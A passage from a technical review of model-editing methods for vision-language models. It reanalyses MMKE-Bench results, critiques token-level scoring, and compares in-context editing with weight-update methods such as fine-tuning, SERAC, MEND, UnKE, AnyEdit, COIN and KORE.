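| | KE | 46.5 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 48.8 | 79.9 | 18.7 |
| | MEND | 51.3 | 47.2 | 46.6 | 41.8 | 97.3 | 75.3 |
| | SERAC | 35.7 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 40.2 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| | IKE | 63.5 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 51.3 | 68.3 | 17.4 |
| Visual semantics | FT-LLM | 49.2 | 48.3 | 47.5 | 14.5 | 77.8 | 16.1 |
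| | FT-Alignment | 28.9 | 51.4 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 100.0 | 11.5 |
| | KE | 47.8 | 38.8 | 37.5 | 24.1 | 74.6 | 8.0 |
| | MEND | 41.2 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 23.3 | 98.3 | 82.9 |
| | SERAC | 29.0 | 30.0 | 29.2 | 20.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| | IKE | 63.5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 26.1 | 64.1 | 19.4 |
| User facts | FT-LLM | 58.2 | 47.8 | 48.6 | 13.1 | 75.1 | 20.4 |
| | FT-Alignment | 42.4 | 40.2 | 43.7 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 10.9 |
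| | KE | 54.9 | 48.7 | 49.5 | 23.7 | 79.5 | 10.8 |
| | MEND | 50.9 | 45.1 | 44.9 | 14.5 | 98.5 | 85.4 |
| | SERAC | 42.2 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| | IKE | 75.7 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 22.9 | 63.5 | 18.9 |

On text questions, IKE's lead over FT-LLM grows from 9.6 points for entities to 14.4 for visual semantics and 17.5 for user facts. It's tempting to conclude that editing through the prompt pays off more as the knowledge gets further from a simple entity fact. The other two models give only partial support for that. The next table shows IKE's lead over FT-LLM in percentage points:

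| Model | Questions | Entities | Visual semantics | User facts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Text reliability | 9.6 | 14.4 | 17.5 |
| | Image reliability | 10.4 | 13.6 | 14.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Text reliability | 7.2 | 11.0 | 21.8 |
| | Image reliability | 12.7 | 10.0 | 15.9 |
| BLIP-2 | Text reliability | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| | Image reliability | 6.0 | 11.3 | 3.7 |

IKE leads in all 18 comparisons, but its lead widens steadily only in the two LLaVA-1.5 rows and MiniGPT-4's text row. In BLIP-2's text row, the lead nearly disappears on user facts, where IKE scores only 13.3%.

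FT-LLM isn't always the best weight-updating editor. On LLaVA-1.5's image questions about visual semantics, FT-Alignment beats it by 3 points. IKE's lead in image reliability over the best weight-updating editor for each kind of knowledge is 10.4 points for entities and 10.5 for visual semantics, so the lead no longer widens on that measure. However, much of FT-Alignment's success depends on the edited photograph. Its score falls from 51.4% to 40.7% on another picture of the same gesture or sign, while IKE's barely changes. The score on new pictures matters more for an assistant that will see a different official in every match, and there IKE leads the best weight update by 13.8 points.

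### SERAC and the unedited model

Du and colleagues don't report scores for the unedited models, but the FT-Alignment rows show them for text questions. Tuning the alignment module doesn't change text-only answers, so FT-Alignment's text reliability must equal the unedited model's.

| Model | Knowledge | Unedited (from FT-Alignment) | SERAC | FT-LLM | IKE |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Entities | 35.72 | 35.70 | 53.89 | 63.49 |
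| | Visual semantics | 28.92 | 29.01 | 49.18 | 63.54 |
| | User facts | 42.40 | 42.24 | 58.18 | 75.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Entities | 31.89 | 31.88 | 49.22 | 56.42 |
| | Visual semantics | 24.93 | 27.08 | 44.45 | 55.44 |
| | User facts | 21.07 | 21.09 | 39.74 | 61.55 |
| BLIP-2 | Entities | 20.89 | 20.90 | 39.21 | 41.88 |
| | Visual semantics | 18.17 | 18.26 | 33.42 | 35.56 |
| | User facts | 7.46 | 7.46 | 12.52 | 13.25 |

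SERAC scores within 0.2 points of the unedited model in eight of the nine rows. The exception is MiniGPT-4 on visual semantics, where SERAC gains about 2 points. Its text and image locality are also lowest there, at 98.7% and 98.8%, as one would expect if the gate occasionally opened.

SERAC's classifier most likely sent nearly every text question to the base model. This is an inference from the scores, because Du and colleagues don't report how often the classifier selected an entry. The classifier may instead have selected the right entry and the counterfactual model failed to use it. That is hard to rule out for LLaVA-1.5, whose counterfactual model comes from the same Vicuna model as its language component. It is much less plausible for BLIP-2, whose counterfactual model was OPT-125M. A language model with only 125 million parameters would be very unlikely to match BLIP-2's own scores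 so closely on all three kinds of knowledge.

Image questions have no such baseline, since FT-Alignment does change those answers. On LLaVA-1.5, though, SERAC has the lowest image reliability of any editor for all three kinds of knowledge, and its image locality is above 99%. That high locality more likely comes from SERAC not applying edits than from accurate retrieval. Du and colleagues suggest that it may come from accurate retrieval, but this should also have raised reliability.

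Du and colleagues' plot of SERAC's loss on the visual-semantic data approaches zero, so there was no obvious training failure. But the classifier may have fit the sample edits without learning to match new ones, which is easy with only 214 training items.

SERAC can apply edits in other settings. Zeng and colleagues measured 98.6% reliability for it on LLaVA-NeXT, close to IKE's 99.9%. In *MedMKEB* (2025), a benchmark for medical vision-language models, SERAC's reliability after ten further edits ranges from 31.8% to 94.9% across five models, and its image locality from 3.7% to 18.8%. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in MMKE-Bench, and the low image locality is similar to what Huang and colleagues found for SERAC on entities. MMKE-Bench is therefore poor evidence about memory-based editing in general, because its results come from one trained version of SERAC whose gate seems to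 have stayed shut.

### Scoring one token at a time

An unedited LLaVA-1.5 scores 42.4% on text questions about invented users, although it can't know anything about them. Some of that score may come from lucky guesses, but much of it is probably due to the scoring method.

Du and colleagues use the token-level accuracy of earlier benchmarks. In its standard form, the scorer gives the model the correct preceding tokens at every step, a practice called teacher forcing. If x is the question with any image, and the right answer consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the score is

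$$\text{Acc}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left\{\arg\max_v\, p(v\mid x,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})=y_t\right\}$$

The model's prediction at step t depends on the correct answer up to that point, even if the model would have written something different. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the procedure as appending the whole correct answer to the question and getting all the predictions in a single pass.

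If the edited answer is "penalty spot" and each word is one token, an unedited model can score 50%. Asked where play restarts after offside, it might begin with "where", as in "where the offence occurred". The scorer marks that token wrong and supplies "penalty" before the model predicts the next token. Almost any language model will then predict "spot", which is marked correct.

On LLaVA-1.5, IKE's text reliability of 63.5% for visual semantics is best compared with the unedited model's 28.9%, a gain of 34.6 points. The gain is 27.8 points for entities and 33.3 for user facts. Du and colleagues conclude that visual semantics and user facts are harder to edit than entities, but here IKE improves both more than it improves entities. The same is true on MiniGPT-4, with gains of 24.5 points for entities, 30.5 for visual semantics and 40.5 for user facts. Only BLIP-2 fits their conclusion, with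 gains of 21.0 points for entities, 17.4 for visual semantics and 5.8 for user facts.

They also report that LLaVA-1.5 is the best of the three models at producing edited knowledge, and attribute this to its size and instruction tuning. But averaged over the three kinds of knowledge, IKE raises text reliability by 31.9 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 31.8 on MiniGPT-4, so LLaVA-1.5's advantage over MiniGPT-4 on these questions comes almost entirely from its higher baseline. Subtracting the baseline is only a rough correction, since the tokens a model already predicts correctly are probably the easiest ones, but it is a fairer comparison than the raw scores.

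*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this scoring overstates an editor's success in text-only language models. When the edited model had to answer freely, six editors averaged 38.5% accuracy on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, compared with about 96% reliability under the usual editing tests. MEND's reliability on these questions dropped from 94.2% to 33.3%.

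They then changed the test one feature at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions. The rows below show where reliability drops, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a fine-tuning editor, and ROME and MEMIT are the locate-then-edit methods described earlier.

| Test condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
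| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The largest drop in scores comes from letting the model generate until it stops on its own. The usual test cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything that follows. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating the name. Removing teacher forcing lowers scores less, and without task instructions it does not lower FT-M's score.

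These percentages don't transfer directly to MMKE-Bench, which uses different models and images and longer edits. But they make it likely that its reliability scores overstate how often a user would get a correct answer. The effect on the comparison between IKE and fine-tuning is harder to predict, because Yang and colleagues didn't test in-context editors. On LLaVA-1.5, Du and colleagues run FT-LLM for 40 training steps on a single edit, which seems likely to produce run-on answers. IKE doesn't change the weights, so the model should stop generating about as it normally does. Free generation might therefore widen IKE's lead.

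### Unrelated questions

IKE's image locality on LLaVA-1.5 is about 19%, so the edit in the prompt changes most answers about unrelated pictures. FT-LLM scores about 18% on the same model. On MiniGPT-4, FT-LLM averages 32.4% and IKE 14.2%.

MEND is a more useful comparison for IKE than SERAC is, because MEND clearly applies edits. On LLaVA-1.5's visual semantics, MEND's image reliability is 46.6%, less than 2 points below FT-LLM's, and its image locality is 82.9%, compared with 16.1% for FT-LLM. Its text reliability is lower, at 41.2%, but still 12 points above the unedited model's. For gestures, the choice between these versions of MEND and IKE depends on whether IKE's extra 15 points of image reliability are worth the damage to unrelated answers. A good gate in front of IKE could change that choice, but Du and colleagues didn't test one.

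MEND's 82.9% may still overstate how well it would protect the meaning of a corner-kick signal, which the locality questions don't test.

### The two-picture portability test

Portability questions for entities chain facts, while those for visual semantics use two joined pictures, as in the question about the colour of the offside official's top. Du and colleagues also use joined pictures to test user facts. For the grey cat, this might mean joining her picture to one of another cat and asking what colour collar the user's cat is wearing.

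On LLaVA-1.5, FT-Alignment has the highest portability for visual semantics at 27.8%, followed by IKE at 26.1%. For user facts, KE, FT-Alignment and IKE are within a percentage point of one another at around 23%. For entities, IKE leads with 51.3%. KE has the highest portability for all three kinds of knowledge on both BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4.

Du and colleagues conclude that parameter-based methods are better at applying edited knowledge in new contexts. This is true of KE but not of weight-updating editors as a group. If SERAC left most answers unedited, its portability score is a rough baseline for the two-picture questions. On visual semantics, FT-LLM scores below SERAC on all three models: 14.5% against 20.7% on LLaVA-1.5, 8.2% against 10.4% on MiniGPT-4, and 2.8% against 3.8% on BLIP-2. MEND is within 3 points of SERAC each time. KE scores 3 to 4 points above SERAC on visual semantics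 and 6 to 10 above it on user facts. With LLaVA-1.5, IKE scores 5 points above SERAC on visual semantics and 9 above it on user facts, but it gains little with the other two models.

The low scores may have more to do with the pictures than with the edits. A model that ignored the edit, but picked one of the two officials at random and correctly named the colour of his top, would be right about half the time, or more often if some pairs wore the same colour. But every editor scores below 30% on visual semantics, which suggests that the models often fail to read the joined picture or word their answers differently from the target. A control question such as "What colour top is the man on the left wearing?" would separate these problems from a failure to use the new meaning, but the published results don't include one.

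The missing control also makes KE's advantage hard to interpret. KE reproduces the edits less reliably than IKE, so it would be odd if it were better at applying them. Its hypernetwork may have learned to shift answers towards the benchmark's short format, which would improve scores on these questions whether or not the model had learned the edit.

### Several edits in a row

Du and colleagues tested sequential editing with FT-LLM, FT-Alignment and SERAC. They left out IKE and KE because the edit samples would also have had to serve as test samples, and they do not explain why MEND is absent. The sequential results therefore include only one stored-example editor, SERAC, and lack the method that led on single edits.

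For visual semantics on LLaVA-1.5, the scores for an edit immediately after it was made and after 10 or 80 further edits were:

| Editor | Later edits | Text reliability | Image reliability | Portability | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FT-LLM | 0 | 49.0 | 49.4 | 10.7 | 76.9 | 16.1 |
| | 10 | 41.5 | 45.1 | 7.6 | 48.2 | 7.0 |
| | 80 | 33.7 | 38.3 | 6.8 | 43.0 | 5.6 |
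| FT-Alignment | 0 | 27.8 | 44.5 | 15.0 | 100.0 | 19.4 |
| | 10 | 27.8 | 29.8 | 7.3 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| | 80 | 27.8 | 27.3 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 0.9 |
| SERAC | 0 | 27.8 | 41.1 | 11.3 | 100.0 | 34.5 |
| | 10 | 27.9 | 29.9 | 11.2 | 99.9 | 13.5 |
| | 80 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 11.3 | 100.0 | 13.3 |

In these runs, FT-LLM loses 15 points of text reliability over 80 edits but still ends with higher scores than SERAC on both kinds of reliability. Du and colleagues summarise the runs by saying that fine-tuning forgets earlier edits while SERAC keeps them, but SERAC's text reliability stays flat because it starts at the unedited model's level, which the FT-Alignment rows again show. User facts follow a similar pattern. After edits for five more users, FT-LLM's text reliability falls from 58.1% to 50.7%, while SERAC's is 42.0%, practically the unedited score.

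SERAC's image reliability on visual semantics contradicts the summary, falling from 41.1% to 29.7% after three more edits and changing little after that. SERAC's retrieval method could explain the drop. A classifier that responds to almost any question about a picture will still retrieve the right edit when memory holds only one entry, but with four entries it has to choose between gestures based on very similar questions and may often choose wrongly. More entries would also capture more unrelated picture questions, which fits the fall in image locality from 34.5% to 13.6%.

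That explanation is tentative because the published tables give different starting scores for SERAC. In the single-edit results for the same model and kind of knowledge, SERAC's image reliability is 30.0% and its image locality is 100.0%, compared with 41.1% and 34.5% here. Different test items could explain a few points, but hardly the 65-point gap in locality. Either the two tables come from versions of SERAC that behaved very differently, or one of them contains an error.

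The BLIP-2 results have a similar discrepancy. SERAC's text reliability on visual semantics is 18.3% in the single-edit table, but in the sequential table it starts at 29.0% and falls to 18.3% after three more edits. The starting figures closely resemble LLaVA-1.5's single-edit scores, so someone may have copied a row into the wrong table, in which case SERAC's scores on BLIP-2 did not drop.

Fine-tuning's advantage over SERAC is also smaller on BLIP-2. After edits for five more users, FT-LLM's image reliability on user facts falls from 27.6% to 14.2%, slightly below SERAC's 14.4%. FT-Alignment's falls from 17.2% to 5.4%. The accumulated updates seem to have left the model less accurate about the user's belongings than it was before any edits.

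### Newer models and genuine gaps in knowledge

LLaVA-1.5 and its contemporaries are now three years old, and current models may handle edits better. Nikandrou and colleagues provide more recent evidence with CulturalBind, a collection of 1,090 cultural concepts and 3,216 images. It covers concepts such as foods and musical instruments, rather than the gestures and personal facts in MMKE-Bench. But an edit must still transfer across different examples of the same concept, much as a gesture edit must transfer across officials. The edits also teach correct information, because they used only concepts that the model had failed to recognise.

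Before any editing, the models were better at describing concepts in words than at recognising them in images. Given only a concept's name, the largest Gemma 3 model tested, with 27 billion parameters, described 82.8% of the concepts correctly, but it scored just 43.1% at identifying them in images. GPT-5.2 scored 90.5% and 44.6% on the same two tests. Increasing Qwen3-VL's size from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters raised its description score by 21 points but its recognition score by less than 2.

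A model may therefore have already learned a rule and fail only to connect it with the image. In CulturalBind, an edit teaches the model to name a concept in a photograph. Some portability questions then require a fact about the pictured concept, such as the region where people commonly play the nadaswaram at weddings. Others use text alone and are about what the concept looks like. Nikandrou and colleagues tested editors that changed parameters and editors that used memory. Both kinds reliably corrected individual recognition errors, but portability remained low throughout, and performance deteriorated quickly when edits were applied in sequence.

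## Controlled comparisons of learning from the prompt and from weight updates

Du and colleagues compared IKE and fine-tuning on MMKE-Bench as complete methods, which differ in more than where the edit is stored. IKE includes demonstrations, while fine-tuning depends on a learning rate and a choice of layer, so IKE's lead doesn't show that the prompt is a better place for an edit than the weights. A controlled comparison gives a model the same information through the prompt and through weight updates, then asks questions it couldn't have answered before. Researchers have done this with text, but the evidence for images is less direct.

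### One gesture rule by two routes

Suppose the description in the offside edit reads, "An official holding the flag overhead in both hands is signalling offside. Play restarts on the penalty spot." If this text is in the prompt, the model has access to all of it when it answers a question. A language model combines earlier words through an operation called attention, which weights those words according to what the model is currently processing. A question about the restart and a question about the pose can therefore draw on different parts of the description.

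A weight update happens before the model receives a user's question. Fine-tuning on the question about the restart makes the model more likely to answer that question with "the penalty spot", and changes its answers to other questions only as a side effect.

| Later question | Description in the prompt | Gradient step on the restart question |
|---|---|---|
| Where does play restart after this signal? (another official) | Stated, if the model matches the pose to the words | Trained, as far as the two photographs produce similar vectors |
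| What offence is this official signalling? | Stated | Untrained, because "offside" was never a target |
| How does an official signal offside? | Stated, in the opposite order | Untrained |
| Does play restart inside the penalty area? | Follows from the text and the layout of the pitch | Untrained |

An untrained answer isn't necessarily wrong, since all these questions share weights with the trained one. But nothing in the loss makes it right.

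Training on the whole description covers more. In *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat such training as supervised learning, with each token as the label for the text before it. The model therefore learns to predict "offside" from the earlier words about the flag, but isn't trained to predict those words from "offside". They trained a small model, Qwen 2 1.5B, on 1,000 invented biographies. Its accuracy on questions rose as it learned the documents, and was much higher with three wordings of each biography than with one, which is all a user supplies by describing a cat once.

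### Reversed facts

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known evidence that training teaches facts in only one direction. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. Some facts put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of...") and others put the description first. When questions followed the training order, the largest model answered 50.0% correctly for name-first facts and 96.7% for description-first facts. When the order was reversed, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%. For name-first facts tested in reverse, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. A larger training set of 40,000 documents didn't help a smaller GPT-3 model.

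Berglund and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Training on "A is B" changes how the model processes A so that B becomes more likely, and the gradient does not depend on whether the model will later need to predict A from B.

They also ran a control with the fact in the prompt, where GPT-3 models of four sizes scored between 96.67% and 100% on reversals. But this test was easier, because the prompt contained the one relevant statement and three worked demonstrations, whereas the fine-tuned model had to recall the fact from among many.

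Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, removed most of that advantage. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset, then gave the original model the same dataset in its prompt and asked both models the same questions. For the largest datasets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because long prompts caused interference and the documents repeated many facts. If anything, leaving out the other documents should have made the prompted model do worse.

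On the celebrity facts, the prompted model scored near the maximum on reversals and the fine-tuned model scored near zero. The test compared the probabilities of four names, so guessing would have scored about 25%, and the untrained model did roughly that. Fine-tuning pushed the score below chance because the model learned to favour names that had been targets in training, whatever the question. The near-zero score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to learn the reversal.

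### Inferences from invented knowledge

Lampinen and colleagues built other datasets from nonsense words, so that the model could not have learned the answers in earlier training. One has a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples. The model must then choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. It again did better with the examples in the prompt than after being trained on them, but the gap was smaller. The nonsense words may be part of the reason, because replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered the prompted model's score considerably.

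Another dataset has 69 syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. The prompted model did much better than the fine-tuned model, which still scored above chance, perhaps because simple word association gives the right answer to some syllogisms.

The largest dataset is closer to a real body of knowledge. It describes 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents, with real relations between them but invented words. The results varied with the type of question:

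- On reworded facts, the prompt had a modest advantage.
- On reversals and syllogisms, its advantage was larger, but fine-tuning scored above chance on reversals. Other facts in the documents may have offered another way to the answer.
- When the training data gave only a new category's parent, and the model had to infer everything else, both routes did badly and the prompt added little.

On some of these questions, including the syllogisms, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. So the advantage of putting documents in the prompt depends partly on how well the model can use them. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini 1.5 models, not newer reasoning models.

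These exceptions matter for the two running examples. An isolated fact about the cat's tablets resembles the celebrity facts, because nothing else in the weights supports a reversal. The offside rule belongs to a body of football knowledge that might help fine-tuning, but the edit contradicts that knowledge. The invented datasets avoid such conflicts by design, so they can't show whether the help or the contradiction would have the larger effect.

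### Writing the inferences into the training data

If the problem is that training leaves some questions out, one remedy is to add them to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues asked a language model to write rephrasings and reversals of each training sentence. They also put the whole dataset in a prompt and asked for everything that followed from combining one document with the rest. They then fine-tuned on the original data plus these additions.

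On the celebrity reversals, this brought fine-tuning close to the prompt's score. On the larger dataset, fine-tuning often scored higher than the prompt. Splitting the expanded documents into separate sentences improved results further, although splitting the original documents sometimes made results worse.

Weights can therefore hold the reversed and inferred facts, but ordinary fine-tuning has no step that derives them. For the offside edit, someone would have to generate "An official signals offside by holding the flag overhead in both hands" and "After offside, play restarts inside the penalty area" before training. The model that writes these sentences must already reason well from a prompt, and training stores its mistakes in the weights along with its correct inferences.

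### Edits written as sentences and paragraphs

The comparisons above concern whole datasets, whereas editing research tests whether a model adopts a single correction. This research has gradually moved from triples to free text. *DUNE* (Akyürek, Pan and colleagues, 2023) contains 951 edits written as sentences, including news events, arithmetic results and scientific principles. One principle is that a tiger population without males will die out. To test whether the model can apply it to a specific case, the matching question is what will happen if the only Siberian tigers left are female.

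They compared fine-tuning on the text of all the edits with three ways of supplying an edit in the prompt. BM25 is a keyword search that always retrieves something. Their SERAC used its usual gate, but the base model also served as the counterfactual model. The last row supplies the correct edit, so retrieval can't fail. These are accuracies for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in per cent:

| Method | New events | Arithmetic | Science |
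|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited model | 39.9 | 43.0 | 55.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.6 | 43.0 | 54.4 |
| SERAC | 40.2 | 59.9 | 55.0 |
| BM25 retrieval | 88.6 | 42.9 | 61.5 |
| Correct edit in the prompt | 90.2 | 82.3 | 62.4 |

Putting an edit in the prompt works very well when the edit more or less contains the answer, as with news. With scientific principles, even the correct edit added less than 7 points, because the model can attend to a rule in the prompt but still has to apply it. On questions about stereotypes, some small models gave more biased answers after reading an edit that warned against bias. For Flan-T5-Base on one set of questions, the share of biased answers rose from 39.4% to 74.4%.

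On new events, SERAC scores almost the same as the unedited model, as it did on MMKE-Bench. Here the base model can use the edits, since it scores 90.2% when given the right one, so SERAC's gate must have missed nearly all of them. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the events used to train the gate did not match those in the test. The result also makes missed edits a more plausible explanation for SERAC's scores on MMKE-Bench. BM25 has the opposite weakness. It always retrieves an edit, even when none is relevant, and it generally reduced accuracy on unrelated questions.

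In *AKEW*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of format by writing the same update as a single triple, as a paragraph, and as a set of triples that ChatGPT extracted from the paragraph. The next table shows the percentage of attempts in which each editor installed a false fact in Mistral 7B. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, trains small added matrices without changing the original weights.

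| Editor | Single triple | Paragraph | Extracted triples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| LoRA | 90.9 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| ROME | 76.0 | Not applicable | 6.5 |
| MEMIT | 80.2 | Not applicable | 10.4 |
| IKE | 95.2 | 75.3 | 44.6 |

IKE loses about 20 points when the edit is written as a paragraph, and LoRA loses 85. Splitting the paragraph into triples makes IKE worse because retrieval can then return the wrong triple. For example, a question about who heads the British government might retrieve Rishi Sunak's date of birth. This is a reason to store the owner's paragraph about the cat whole.

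Questions that require several steps remained hard with either method. When the edits were paragraphs, LoRA answered 5.1% of these questions correctly. MeLLo, which breaks a question into parts and looks up an edit for each, answered 34.5%.

### Weight updates designed for long text

Wu and colleagues could not give paragraphs to ROME and MEMIT because both methods need a subject. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything is Editable*, measured how much ROME depends on the subject. When ROME took its key from the last token of the question instead, its accuracy fell from 77.9% to 44.1%, and on paraphrased questions from 68.4% to 23.6%. These text edits had a subject available, but a gesture has none, so the problem is probably at least as bad for images.

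Their own editor, UnKE, does not rely on the subject. It searches for a vector that, when placed at the last token of a question, makes the later layers generate the entire new text. It then adjusts an earlier layer to produce that vector, while keeping the layer's outputs for other text nearly constant.

Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue in *AnyEdit* that one vector can't control a long answer, and found that leading editing methods work less well beyond about 100 tokens. AnyEdit divides the text into chunks and edits the last token of each in turn, so that each chunk leads to the next. They report an average improvement of 21.5% over strong baselines on long and varied texts.

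In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions about individual facts in the edited text instead of asking it to reproduce the text. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B. They measure how much the model's wording overlaps with the right answer (ROUGE-L F1), so even the unedited model scores above zero.

| Editor | AKEW, sentence completion | AKEW, questions | UnKEBench, questions |
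|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited model | 17.6 | 36.7 | 17.5 |
| AnyEdit | 19.7 | 35.3 | 13.6 |
| UnKE | 19.2 | 34.4 | 17.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.8 | 42.8 | 36.0 |
| COIN | 60.2 | 47.0 | 44.5 |

AnyEdit and UnKE score hardly differently from no editing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that both methods tie the text to the question used for the edit, so the model can recite the text but can't answer other questions about it. The AnyEdit experiments included sub-questions, so the two papers partly disagree, but a method that worked well on facts within a passage should have scored higher here.

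Plain fine-tuning does much better in this table than in Wu and colleagues' results. Its ranking against ROME even reverses on MQuAKE's multi-step questions, which both teams used with single facts as edits. Wu and colleagues measured 5.4% for fine-tuning and 31.1% for ROME on Mistral, while Zhou and colleagues report 71.7 for fine-tuning and 42.0 for ROME on Llama 3. Different models and scoring could explain some of this, but probably not a reversal of that size. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, also considered the earlier failures of fine-tuning abnormal and looked for causes in how researchers had set it up. Their tuned version beat the previous best methods, and its lead in batch editing grew from 6.78% to 10.80% with larger batches. AKEW's 1.1% for paragraphs is therefore better evidence about one way of fine-tuning than about weight updates in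 general.

Fine-tuning still has a weakness with long descriptions. Zhou and colleagues found that the later a fact appears in the edited text, the worse the model recalls it, with scores falling by up to 56.0%. When they put the preceding text before the question, making sure it didn't contain the answer, the probability of the right answer almost recovered. The fact was in the weights, but the model needed the earlier sentences to recall it, which they call context reliance.

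They also prove that a single gradient step can cause it in a simplified transformer, where almost all the attention goes to one relevant token and one context token. The overlap formula for fine-tuning gives the intuition. Let p and q be perpendicular vectors of length 1 for the relevant word and its context, and suppose that the layer receives their normalised sum during the edit:

$$u=\frac{p+q}{\sqrt2},\qquad u^\top u=1,\qquad u^\top p=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71$$

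If a later question supplies only p, the push towards the new answer falls to 71% of its strength. Any old answer tied to p, which was at 71% while the context was present, returns to full strength and can then outweigh the new one.

The restart comes last in the offside description. A model trained on the whole passage might name the penalty spot when prompted with the sentence about the flag, but still give the old restart when a user asks directly.

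Two obvious fixes did not work. Training on separate sentences slightly improved recall of later facts but reduced recall of earlier ones, probably because sentences containing "it" or "she" no longer made clear what they were about. Paraphrasing the passage lowered recall at every position. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' results, but their biographies were short lists of attributes, and paraphrasing a long passage without reordering it leaves each fact in the same context. The additions that helped in Lampinen and colleagues' work explicitly stated reversals and consequences rather than only rewording the text.

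COIN, the editor Zhou and colleagues propose, adds a penalty when the model's next-word predictions from the full passage differ from its predictions from only the last few tokens. A second penalty protects unrelated knowledge. COIN reduced the drop between the first and last facts from 41.8% to 22.9%. The main comparison has no in-context editor, so it shows that weight updates have improved at handling free text, but it doesn't show how much of IKE's lead remains.

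### Expanded training data for images

*KORE* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies expanded training data to vision-language models. It starts from an image and a text about a news event or an entity. GPT-4o turns the text into a caption, short questions with answers, and a dialogue of up to ten rounds, and an image search adds more pictures. The vision-language model then trains on all of it.

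KORE also limits the update to directions that existing tasks barely use. It collects the inputs to each layer on 256 sample tasks in a matrix X and computes C = XXᵀ. LoRA changes the layer's weights from W₀ to W₀ + BA, and KORE chooses A so that

$$AC\approx0\quad\Rightarrow\quad(W_0+BA)C\approx W_0C$$

It then freezes A and trains only B. Whatever B becomes, inputs like those in the sample produce nearly the same output as before.

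The adaptation score below averages two measures of free-form answers about the new knowledge, and the retention score averages 12 general benchmarks grouped by ability. The model is LLaVA-1.5 7B.

| Method | Adaptation | Retention |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unedited model | 7.12 | 46.74 |
| LoRA | 16.77 | 33.47 |
| Replay (retraining on old data as well) | 14.67 | 43.00 |
| KORE | 35.96 | 40.00 |
| KORE without expanded data | 14.57 | 40.16 |
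| KORE without the constraint | 38.82 | 35.78 |

The expanded data account for nearly all of the gain in adaptation. Ordinary rephrasing of the text without the constraint scored only 20.29. KORE also beat LoRA on the newer Qwen2.5-VL 7B, by 27.14 to 14.29 on adaptation and 58.31 to 38.16 on retention, though both scored below the unedited model's 66.89 on retention.

This is good evidence that the benefit of expanded data carries over from text to images. It is weaker evidence that the model can reason with what it learned, because GPT-4o wrote the training questions from the same texts that the test questions come from, so the two sets may often be similar. LLaVA-1.5's output also contained the right answer only 30.65% of the time, although this test is harder than MMKE-Bench's token-by-token scoring because the model writes freely.

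None of the nine methods compared with KORE retrieves the text or places it in the prompt. For images, the claim that a prompt supports more flexible use than a weight update therefore still rests mainly on the text experiments and IKE's results. The text experiments also don't test whether a model can match a pose in a photograph to words about a flag, which every gesture question requires. If the model can't do that, reasoning well from the description won't help.

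Personal facts pose a more practical problem for KORE, because its image search can't find more photographs of the owner's cat. The search works for a public figure or a news event, and would probably find more officials making the substitution signal.

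## Experiments with hundreds or thousands of edits

The sequential runs in MMKE-Bench cover up to 80 later edits. Other experiments make up to 1,000 edits, which fix answers about pictures (the E-VQA part of MMEdit), captions (its E-IC part) or the names of entities (VLKEB). None of them edits gestures or facts about users, so they provide only indirect evidence about the offside signal and the grey cat.

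### How accumulated edits fail

With a weight-updating editor, all the updates end up in the same layers. Suppose edit t has the input vector u_t and pushes the layer's output in the direction δ_t. After T edits, a later question h produces

$$W_Th=W_0h-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\,(u_t^\top h)$$

Suppose all these vectors have length 1 and an unrelated question overlaps each of 1,000 edits by 0.05. If the δ_t all point the same way, the total disturbance to that question is 50 times one edit's effect on its own question. If they point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, and the disturbance is about 1.6 times that effect.

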